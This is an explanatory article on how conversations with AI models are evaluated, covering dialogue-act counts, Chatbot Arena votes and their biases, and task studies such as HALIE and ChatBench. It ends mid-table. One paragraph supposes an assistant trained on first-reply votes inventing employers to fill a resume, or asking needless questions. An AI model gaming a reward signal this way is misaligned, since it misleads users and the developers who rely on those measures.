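# Evaluating conversations with AI assistants: whole-interaction judgments and counts of dialogue acts

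## What can be measured in a conversation with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program, now nearly always a large language model behind a chat window, that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these assistants to draft letters, fix code, plan trips and talk through personal troubles, often over many messages, and the companies that build them need a way to tell whether the conversations go well. The two main approaches are to judge a conversation as a whole, for instance by asking users which of two assistants they prefer, and to label and count particular moves within it, such as questions the assistant asks before it answers. Both kinds of data are easy to collect in bulk. What the user gained from the conversation is much harder to observe, and most of the argument about evaluation concerns how closely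 these measurements reflect it.

### Basic terms

A turn is one message by one participant, whatever its length. A dialogue act is what a message does in the conversation, such as asking, acknowledging or correcting. The idea comes from the study of talk between people, and Jurafsky and Martin (*Conversation and its Structure*, 2026) expect such concepts to help with conversations between people and language models too. An international standard for labelling dialogue acts dates from 2012, according to DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2*. Under the standard, an act has a function and a content. "Which job is this for?" and "Do you have a degree?" have the same function, asking, but different contents.

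A single turn can contain several dialogue acts. *Dialogue Act Segmentation for Vietnamese Human-Human Conversational Texts* (2017) gives the example of a message meaning "hello are you fine", which is a greeting followed by a question. An evaluator who gives each turn one label will therefore count fewer acts in the same conversation than one who labels each part of a turn.

Act-level evaluation means labelling such moves and measuring how often, where and by whom they occur. End-to-end evaluation means judging an interaction as a whole, by a vote, a rating or a task result, without scoring its separate moves. Despite its name, it does not require following the user to the end of the task. The judgment covers more than the language model. Yang points out in *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, a Stanford lecture, that a small delay in showing suggestions can easily change end-to-end quality.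 A user who gives a low rating may be reacting to the delay, the page layout or the words.

A user outcome is a change that the interaction causes for the user, such as a correct decision, a new skill, time saved, or better or worse well-being. If someone would have found the same job without the assistant, getting that job is not an outcome of the interaction. Measuring an outcome therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant, usually made by randomly assigning people to have its help or go without.

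Evaluation research already makes a related distinction between intrinsic evaluation, which looks at a system on its own, and extrinsic evaluation, which looks at the system in use. But sources disagree about where users' opinions belong. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 papers by Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, classifies satisfaction and enjoyment as extrinsic. Yang's lecture classifies human ratings and users' willingness to recommend a system as intrinsic. Since a user's approval can count as a property of the system in one scheme and an effect on the world in another, it is safer to keep it separate from both.

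### One request, two assistants

Suppose a hospital nurse wants to become a school nurse and types "write me a resume". *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses this request as an example and considers it so underspecified that the user will have to go back and forth with any assistant, whatever the first reply is. Assistant A immediately writes a tidy one-page resume for a "motivated professional", with blanks for the employers and dates. Assistant B first asks two questions, which job the resume is for and what work the user has done so far, and then writes a resume from the nurse's answers.

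Four evaluators could study this case with four different instruments.

| Measurement | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote after the first reply | The user judges a complete but generic page | The user judges two questions and no resume |
| Count of clarifying questions | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfaction rating at the end | The user's opinion of a quick first draft and any rewriting that followed | The user's opinion of a slower start and a resume based on the answers |
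| Check of the finished resume | Factual errors, gaps, fit with the job advertisement | The same |

A nurse who wants to see something on the screen may vote for A, and one who notices that the page is no use for a school may vote for B. Neither vote can reflect the quality of B's resume, because B has not written it yet. This is partly because of when the nurse votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare unnamed models, may continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons (one assistant is better, the other is better, a tie, or both are bad). A visitor who answered B's questions before voting would be judging something quite different from one who voted straight away.

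Clarifying questions, which are asked to settle what the other participant meant or wants, are easy to count. B's count would still be 2 if it had asked about the nurse's preferred font and paper size, or had asked good questions and then ignored the answers. Evaluators can also label the user's messages. The nurse might tell A, "I'm a nurse, not an office manager," which an evaluator who labels both participants would record as a repair by the user, meaning a message that corrects a misunderstanding. After one or two such corrections, A's resume could well be as good as B's, but the nurse would have had to point out what was missing, whereas B found out by asking.

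The rating at the end covers the finished document, which is an advantage over the early vote. But the nurse may be a poor judge of what a school wants to read and may overlook mistakes. B's questions could even make the nurse more likely to overlook them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which users who had first answered two clarifying questions were more satisfied but accepted more faulty answers unchanged.

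Someone who never sees the conversation can check the resume. A reader with the nurse's real work history and the job advertisement can look for invented certificates, missing licences and spelling errors. This check would penalise a fluent resume that doesn't match the nurse's history, however pleasant the chat was. It doesn't measure whether the nurse gets the job, which is the outcome the nurse cares about most.

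### Doing, liking, believing and gaining

The example separates four things that evaluations often run together:

- what the assistant did (B asked two questions);
- what the user liked (the nurse preferred one reply, or enjoyed the exchange);
- what the user believes was gained (the nurse thinks the resume saved an hour and will impress the school);
- what the user in fact gained (the minutes saved, the interview, the job).

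Act-level evaluation measures what the assistant and the user did. End-to-end evaluation covers three other things: how much the user liked the conversation, what they believe they gained from it, and what they actually gained. A vote mostly records liking. A satisfaction rating mixes liking with believed gain, in unknown proportions. A task result comes closest to measuring actual gain. Two end-to-end evaluations of the same assistant can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

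Braggaar and colleagues reviewed papers on systems built for defined jobs, such as handling a return of shoes, and counted 109 different qualities that researchers had tried to measure. Satisfaction was the most common. Some researchers defined it as getting what one expected, others defined it partly as finding the system useful, and some just asked for one number on a scale. All of them measured it by asking people. That is reasonable for a feeling, but a satisfaction score cannot show whether users who think they benefited actually did. The review also cites an older finding that perceived waiting time predicted satisfaction better than actual waiting time did.

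How much people like a model can have little to do with the quality of the work they produce with it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models each and three tasks: recreating an image, writing an outreach message and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as a stronger one or as a weaker one. The description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's real ability, but it did affect people's opinions of the model. Three tasks of practice narrowed the gap in opinions without closing it. On two scales of impressions, the change from before to after the tasks had almost no relation to the quality of the work (coefficients of -0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant) but a clear relation to whether the model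 had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

Whether a model met expectations is itself an opinion, so its link to a general impression is unsurprising. Morabito and colleagues also extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but their participants used one model and knew, or thought they knew, which one it was. Chatbot Arena hides the names until after the vote, which prevents a model's reputation from affecting the result in at least this way. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction ratings for a branded product.

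People's beliefs about how much time AI saves can be even less accurate. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as arithmetic, spell-checking and simple questions. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and others did the tasks. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier versions, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Nearly all of the error was in the estimates for working with AI; participants predicted the unaided times quite well. Experience may not correct the error, since in another of the studies people agreed more strongly that AI was faster after they had just used it. All of these tasks took under five minutes, so typing a prompt could take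 up a large share of the time. The same gap may not appear in longer tasks such as writing a resume.

Users can also underrate what they have gained. Yang's lecture reports a study of Rehearsal, a system in which people practise handling conflicts with a simulated angry person. Practice with Rehearsal improved how participants dealt with an actual conflict, while ordinary training material improved only their knowledge of conflict strategies. Confidence in handling conflict fell in both groups, but more among those who had practised. An evaluator who relied on self-reported confidence would have chosen the worse form of training. Yang suggests that people who know little about a skill tend to overrate themselves, and that practice shows them how hard it is.

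Liking, believing and gaining can differ even within one person's answers. *Evaluating LLMs in Experiential Context* (Dierk, Healey and Dogan, 2025) describes a study of a tool that helps people come up with research questions. One version of the tool made participants feel more creative, but they rated the questions from a different version as more creative.

Measuring the nurse's actual gain would take work on the scale of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), which reports a 2021 experiment with 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labour market. A random half got a writing tool that underlined errors in their profiles, which serve as resumes on the site, and suggested corrections. The study followed the effect of this help through to hiring, but it didn't test clarifying questions because there was no conversation.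 Jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to get hired, and their employers were as satisfied as those in the comparison group (8.84 against 8.835 on a ten-point scale). The satisfaction ratings matter because better writing might have misled employers into hiring weaker workers.

Even so, the experiment could not show whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants. Although the main analysis included nearly 195,000 people, the estimate of 8% still had a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Very few evaluations of AI assistants could enrol that many people or wait months to see who finds work. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to use votes, ratings and act counts, which are available now when the outcome mostly is not.

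### Where the contrast comes from

Shaikh and colleagues chose explicitly between the two approaches. To study how well people and language models establish common ground, meaning what the participants in a conversation mutually take to be understood, they labelled "discrete grounding acts", the dialogue acts that build, check or repair common ground. They contrasted this with "end-to-end evaluation", such as asking users for an overall verdict, for which they cited two works. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by users' votes between pairs. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces HALIE, a framework for studying people while they work on a task with a model.

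The two cited works differ more than their shared label suggests. HALIE includes users' ratings and the accuracy of the result, but also measures of the process, such as how many queries a user sends and how much they edit the text. These are not dialogue acts, but they also describe what happens during the interaction. Whole-interaction judgments and counts of dialogue acts therefore differ in emphasis, and a researcher can collect a vote, a set of act labels and a task result from the same conversation.

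What divides people in practice is how much weight each measurement can bear, and three claims are in dispute.

Chiang and colleagues report that crowd votes agree well with those of expert raters, which is a good reason to think that voters notice quality in a reply. But this agreement doesn't show that votes reflect how a conversation turns out, because an expert who reads only the first replies to the nurse's request, like any other voter, has no finished resume from B to judge.

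Dialogue acts may also track outcomes. Shaikh and colleagues found that trouble early in a conversation predicts more trouble later, which suggests that the acts they label reflect how the conversation is going. But they also used dialogue acts to identify the later trouble, so the finding doesn't show whether users who make fewer repairs end up with better resumes.

The claim that either measure is safe to train on is the boldest, because a measure that follows outcomes reasonably well may stop doing so once developers optimise for it. Developers commonly train a model to produce replies that score higher with a reward model, a second model that scores replies, usually after learning from people's preferences. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that their model for forecasting users' grounding acts could serve as one. An assistant trained to win votes on the first reply might fill the blanks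 in the nurse's resume with invented employers, because a full page looks better than one with gaps. One trained to ask clarifying questions might keep asking them after the nurse has pasted in a complete work history and the job advertisement.

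## How blind preference votes rank chatbots, and what distorts them

The most widely quoted preference votes come from Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. Developers and journalists follow its chatbot rankings closely. Its voting is almost pure end-to-end evaluation, because nobody tells voters what to look for.

### Why ask users at all

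Many tests of language models come with an answer key, which works for a chemistry exam, but nobody can write one for the nurse's resume. Even Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who criticize Arena's treatment of different developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, write that academic multiple-choice tests had failed to reflect the open-ended ways people use these models.

Visitors to Arena bring their own questions, so they know what they wanted and often know whether they got it. New questions arrive every day, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers in advance. A vote can also reflect qualities that few evaluators would have put on a scoring sheet. The nurse, for example, may reject a resume because it sounds like an advertisement. LMArena also argued that because preferences are "subjective, diverse, and complex", everyone should be able to contribute to the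 progress of AI.

The agreement between crowd votes and expert votes is some evidence that people don't simply vote for charm. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides further evidence. It used a language model to grade the accuracy of 256,634 answers from Arena, then estimated what voters had rewarded. Accuracy was the most valued attribute, although style mattered too and users differed widely in how much they cared about either. When a second model graded a sample, the two models put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). The grader will have missed some errors, but voters evidently reward correct answers at least some of the time.

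### From prompt to vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the voting procedure as of November 2026. A visitor types a prompt, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers without the models' names. The visitor can vote right away or send more messages, which the same two models answer. After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws a new pair for the next prompt.

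The classic version's four buttons let voters decline to pick a winner. In the English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 that Fradkin and colleagues studied, voters chose the left-hand answer 34% of the time and the right-hand answer 35%. They declared a tie 17% of the time and rejected both answers 15% of the time, so almost a third of the votes had no winner. Votes with a winner are called decisive votes.

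According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from anonymous comparisons count towards the ranking, although visitors can also pick two models by name or talk to a single model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several further filters. For example, Arena looks for conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically odd.

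In May 2026, Arena made its votes less uniform by starting to count those from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It does this with 10% of such chats. These users are already in a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. They can choose A or B or skip, so none of the counted votes are ties. Arena found two new biases in this data, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

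Arena's FAQ, leaderboard and policy pages do not give the share of votes cast after a single turn. The public log of votes up to August 2024 records the number of turns in each battle, so a researcher could work out the share for those years, but the converted chats have changed the mix since then. The share matters because a vote after one turn can miss the benefit of a clarifying question, as with the two resume writers.

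On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena also ranks systems that make images, videos and websites, and in October it added an Alignment Index for the reliability of AI agents. Across the platform, Arena counts more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users.

### One score per model

The obvious way to rank the models would be to compare how often each one wins. But a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often than an equally good model that meets strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor. On the scale Arena uses, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, the expected share of decisive votes for model A against model B is

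P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models that have never been compared directly still get comparable scores if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so if Arena added 500 points to every model's score, the formula would predict the same votes.

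If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is about 0.56, and A should win 1 / 1.56, or 64%, of decisive votes. A lead of 20 points gives 53%. By a standard calculation, telling that from an even split takes roughly 2,400 decisive votes between the two models, for a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (its significance level).

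*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for a stricter test with 90% power. The number of judgments needed is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is the win rate's distance from one half. The table applies both standards.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes | Votes needed, 80% power | Votes needed, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
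| 100 | 64% | about 100 | about 130 |
| 20 | 53% | about 2,400 | about 3,200 |
| 7 | 51% | about 19,000 | about 26,000 |

The last two rows match actual gaps on the text leaderboard. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of second place and 20 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in fifth. The formula predicts that voters with a preference would choose the leader over the fifth-placed model about 53 times in 100. Arena has more than nine million votes, and a model's score depends on its results against every opponent, so Arena may well be able to establish that such a lead is real, though most users would hardly notice it.

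Smaller evaluations can collect too few votes to distinguish similar models. Lee looked at pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes between them and found that 17.6% of the pairs had split 60 to 40 or closer. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of a small pilot, which implies that the evaluator needs 731 votes to detect a difference. The calculation leaves out ties, so it tends to underestimate the number needed. Lee puts typical Arena budgets for a single pair at 500 votes or fewer. A company in this position that collects 500 votes and finds no significant difference can't conclude that its new model is as good as the old one. Lee also proves that testing some prompts more heavily than others helps little when the difference between two models is small and spread across all kinds of prompts.

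All of this concerns chance error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The distortions below do not go away just because more people vote.

### Length and formatting

In 2024 people were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with neat headings and lists. LMSYS describes its remedy, style control, in *Does style matter?* (2024).

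The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry calculation, so the odds of a win depend on the gap in the models' scores and on four differences between the two answers: length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the total, (A − B) / (A + B), because an extra 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) matter far more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. It then rescales the results so that the four effects are comparable. A model's score no longer includes whatever part of its success the style differences can explain.

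Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. Between two equally strong models, 0.249 means that the answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure wins 56% of decisive votes. A lead of about 43 points would do the same. Several models changed places once LMSYS took style into account:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
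|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length seems to matter much more. This is probably because long answers also contain more lists and headings, so the calculation can't cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 with only formatting controlled, but fell to 0.031 when length was controlled as well.

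LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may go together with quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and may also get more of them right, in which case style control takes away credit that the model deserved. A randomised trial could settle this by showing different people a short and a long version of the same answer, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, have since extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025, Arena went back to plain Bradley-Terry scores for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

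It is also debatable whether style is a distortion at all. Style control treats style the same way whether someone asks for the capital of Mongolia, where three headings add nothing, or for a resume, as the nurse did, where layout is part of the quality.

### Private tests and unequal exposure

Companies use Arena to try out models before release. Suppose a company enters twenty versions under code names and publishes only the one with the highest score. That version's lead will be partly real and partly due to luck in who voted and what they asked. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for the nineteen entries that stayed private, so the published score will tend to be too high.

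Singh and colleagues found that this had happened in practice. They combined data on 2 million battles with records for 243 models and identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in spring 2025. Google had 10 between January and March, and university laboratories had none.

The size of the resulting advantage is disputed. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated advantage of about 50 points for 20 private versions, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10. Arena objected that the original simulation only drew random numbers from a bell curve whose width the critics had chosen. Arena itself estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

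These figures partly measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind Arena's reply, simulated identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck. The critics simulated a family of models that vary in strength, and a company that picks the strongest of these has found a better model. Arena considers that a good use of its site. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that the chosen model is the one Arena's voters like best, and other users may not agree.

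Singh and colleagues also tested this by entering the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by entering many versions and keeping the best. With margins of error of about 20 points, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score a little over 20 points too high. With more votes for each entry, that excess shrinks towards Arena's figure of 11.

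The effect of luck also fades after publication, because new votes arrive that played no part in the company's choice of which version to publish. Since September 2025 Arena has labelled the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until enough such votes have arrived. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck. The critics wanted Arena to go further by banning the withdrawal of results and setting a public limit on versions, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains neither measure. Companies may test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a model during testing.

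LMSYS (2024) announced in March of that year that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, so Singh and colleagues went too far in calling private testing an unstated policy. But Arena's reply promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

Even fresh votes can mislead if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one the public can use. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. For models listed shortly before release, it now requires written confirmation that the public will get the same model.

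The other main charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that some models appear in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models included only 47.

Arena defends showing some models more often on the grounds that visitors like to meet the best models and that new models need votes quickly. When it calculates the scores, it gives less weight to the pairings it showed too often, and according to its policy the scores "remain unbiased" however it chooses the pairs. Since June 2025 it has also published a list of the models it retires. Reweighting is a sound answer to the charge that unequal exposure skews the scores, but it doesn't make access to data more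 equal. A company whose models appear more often collects more of the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of these questions, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

Both the critics and Arena have something to gain. Singh and several of the other critics work for Cohere, which enters models in Arena's rankings and began the investigation after one of them seemed to appear too rarely. Arena sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks, and its revenue has reached an annual rate of $100 million.

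### Closely related models

Giving each model one score means that if A beats B two to one, and B beats C two to one, then A must beat C four to one, even if A and C have never been compared. This rule is the pairwise form of Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

Choice theorists soon found cases in which it should fail. If two recordings of the same piece of music differ only in that one is slightly cleaner, most listeners will pick the cleaner one. When either recording is compared with a different piece, the choice becomes a matter of taste, and a little background noise hardly counts. The cleaner recording therefore beats the noisier one by more than its general popularity would suggest.

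Many chatbots are closely related, such as dated versions of one model or large and small models from the same generation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how much more one-sided votes are between related models than between unrelated models with the same gap in scores. Votes between versions of one model were as one-sided as the formula would predict for a gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes from one generation and 12% for other models from the same laboratory.

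For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. The head-to-head votes therefore put the gap between them at about 105 rating points, compared with 73 based on shared opponents.

The estimate for versions of one model depends on how ties are counted. Related models also tie more often, and when Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, the estimate fell from 37% to 19%. A set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern but was too small to be conclusive about each kind of pair separately. Answers with similar wording also produced the effect, which fits the explanation that voters concentrate on the few things that differ.

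Bakshi and colleagues then corrected for this problem, and the order of the leaderboard barely changed, so someone who only wants to know roughly where a model stands can ignore it. But the published scores get comparisons between successive versions of a model wrong. A developer deciding whether to replace last month's version with this month's would do better to look at direct votes between the two.

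### Voters who become harder to please

A vote also depends on what the voter has come to expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests this with 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. These were either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models with fixed, downloadable weights. If people judged the same pair differently a year later, a change in the models could not be the reason.

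They did judge it differently. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1% over the period. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both years, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions do not seem to explain it, since the rise also appeared among easy English prompts and in single-turn conversations. Nor does a change in the crowd, or not by itself. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the same people became harsher. (The log identifies voters by network address, so a few of these "people" may be whole offices.)

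Meanwhile, voters continued to agree on which model was better. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). People had raised their standards for both answers by about the same amount, so the change canceled out when they compared the two.

This is a strong argument for comparing models instead of rating them one at a time. Over the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would be expected to beat the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). The rejection rate alone would have suggested that chatbots had made no progress. A company that tracks satisfaction with its assistant could likewise see ratings fall even though the assistant hasn't changed. The study's remedy is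 to keep a few old models in the test as a fixed point of reference and subtract the trend in their ratings, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Whose preference, and for what

Even after Arena has dealt with these problems, a high rank still reflects the preferences of particular people about particular prompts. Arena describes its visitors as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose whether to visit and whether to vote, so they may not resemble the users of any given product. Programmers are certainly among them. In November 2026, 3,086,586 votes on the text leaderboard, about a third of the total, concerned software and IT.

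In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from spring and summer 2025 by topic and found that the models' ranking changed from one topic to another. A hospital that wants an assistant for its patients may therefore do better with a model ranked lower overall. Some of the votes also look close to arbitrary. More than a thousand prompts were only a greeting such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the replies often barely differed.

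Even for a single topic there may be no best model, because people want different things. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates of voters' tastes to simulate a service that chooses among the answers of ten models. Their statistical model predicted that users would prefer the service's choice to that of the best single model 54% of the time if the service used only the prompt, and 65% of the time if it also used the user's tastes. No real users took part in the simulation, but the results suggest that one overall score hides a good deal of disagreement. Votes alone cannot show whether people are better off with the assistant they prefer.

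A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason. If the nurse chooses the assistant that asked two questions, Arena records only that it won. The nurse may have chosen it for the questions, for its friendlier opening line, or because the other resume had blanks. More votes of the same kind won't separate these explanations. An evaluator might begin to separate them with style control, because its calculation can include any measurable feature of an answer. LMSYS chose length and formatting, which a computer can count without interpreting the text. To find out whether clarifying questions win votes, someone would first have to label which answers contain one. The result would still be a correlation, since assistants that ask good questions may be better in other ways too.

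## Studying the whole interaction while people do a task

When someone votes on Arena, nobody else knows what they were trying to do or whether they managed it. Researchers can learn both by recruiting people, setting them a task, recording everything they do with the assistant and checking the result. This is still end-to-end evaluation, but it produces a task result, the users' opinions and a record of the process.

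Lee and colleagues' HALIE framework is a general plan for such studies. It covers the whole system: the model, the screen the user sees, and the software in between, which determines what text the model receives and how its reply is displayed.

### States, actions and traces

HALIE describes a system by its states and the actions a user can take. A state is roughly what is on the screen at one moment, plus anything the system stores out of sight. In a quiz, the state consists of the question, the text in the user's input box and the model's latest reply. Typing a letter, clicking "generate" and choosing answer B are all actions. Each action leads to a new state. Clicking "generate", for example, sends the typed text to the model and puts its reply on the screen. An interaction trace is the whole sequence of states and actions. Researchers can replay a trace, count the user's queries, or check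 what the user had read before choosing an answer.

The framework sorts measurements along three dimensions. A measurement can concern the process or the final output. It can come from the user (first person) or from another source (third party), such as a paid judge or an automatic count. And it can concern quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. The combinations give eight kinds of metric. The table has one example of each from the tasks that Lee and colleagues designed.

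| What and whose view | Quality | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Process, first person | Helpfulness of the assistant (quiz) | Enjoyment (crossword) |
| Process, third party | Number of queries (quiz) | Number of queries (crossword) |
| Output, first person | Whether a summary matches its source | Satisfaction with one's own metaphors |
| Output, third party | Accuracy of the answers (quiz) | Interestingness of the metaphors |

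Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) cover only the bottom-left cell. The number of queries appears twice because it means different things in different tasks. Fewer queries in a quiz mean less effort, but more queries in a crossword, which people do for fun, may mean that they like using the assistant. Even in a quiz, a low count is ambiguous because a user who immediately believes a wrong answer also makes only one query.

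### Five tasks with models from the GPT-3 period

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces from paid online workers. The five tasks were chatting about a social situation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, editing summaries and writing metaphors. The study used four models that are now outdated: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and Jumbo from AI21 Labs. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage to follow instructions, but not Davinci.

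In the quiz, 342 users answered half of the questions with a model available and half without. Users with TextDavinci got 69% right and made 1.78 queries per question, while users with Davinci got 48% right and made 2.66 queries. Users consulted the model 86% of the time when it was available, and these figures cover only those questions.

A model's score when answering alone did not always predict how well its users would do. TextBabbage was the worst of the four models alone on nutrition questions, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the highest accuracy. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may use a model to look up relevant facts instead of asking it for the answer. But such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions, so one or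 two unusual questions could have produced them. The reversals are a good reason to test models with users, but weak evidence about how often the rankings change.

The traces also showed users learning how to prompt their model. One Davinci user found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. A benchmark that sends every model the same wording would not measure this learning.

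In the crossword task, players' ratings of a model's helpfulness did not reliably match how well they did with it. The 350 players rated TextDavinci the most helpful model (3.14 out of 5, with no other model above 2.27). However, its users got significantly more letters correct than users of other models on only one of the five puzzles, and they did significantly worse on another. TextBabbage narrowly came second for helpfulness, but its users had the lowest accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident errors misled users. For example, when one player asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage wrongly answered "The United States".

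Each model had about 18 players per puzzle, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit on any one puzzle, and TextDavinci's users had the highest accuracy over all five puzzles (63% of letters). Every player had help from a model, so the results can't show whether any of the four models was better than no help.

In the social chats, 189 users marked individual replies. TextDavinci did better than Davinci on most ratings, including whether replies made sense (94% against 89%) and whether they were interesting (36% against 27%). Yet the same share of each model's replies, 91%, did not put users off continuing the chat. Davinci's one clear advantage was that more of its replies were specific to what the user had said (92% against 83%). Given the message "I have a cat", TextDavinci asked for the cat's name all five times, while Davinci's replies ranged from "What kind of cat?"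 to "This sentence is false." Lee and colleagues think specificity may explain why users were willing to continue, but the models differed in too many ways to be sure.

Users and outside judges also disagreed about summaries. Users found TextDavinci's drafts the most helpful and edited them least, but judges rated TextBabbage's as more faithful to the source (89% versus 65%). TextBabbage had copied much longer passages from the documents, which keeps a summary accurate but doesn't necessarily make it a good draft.

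### Models alone and in users' hands

Lee and colleagues speculated that newer models, which companies train for chat, might have narrowed the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs with users. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a version of the quiz with 396 questions instead of 30. Their main study had 650 paid participants, who answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The website disabled copying, so people had to type their own prompts. Chang and colleagues also put each question to each model 50 times with no user involved and let it answer in its own words.

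The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each subject. "People alone" has two figures, one for people assigned to GPT-4o and one for those assigned to Llama. The figures for people with a model come from participants who could use it straight away.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 / 81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
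| High school mathematics | 41 / 45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
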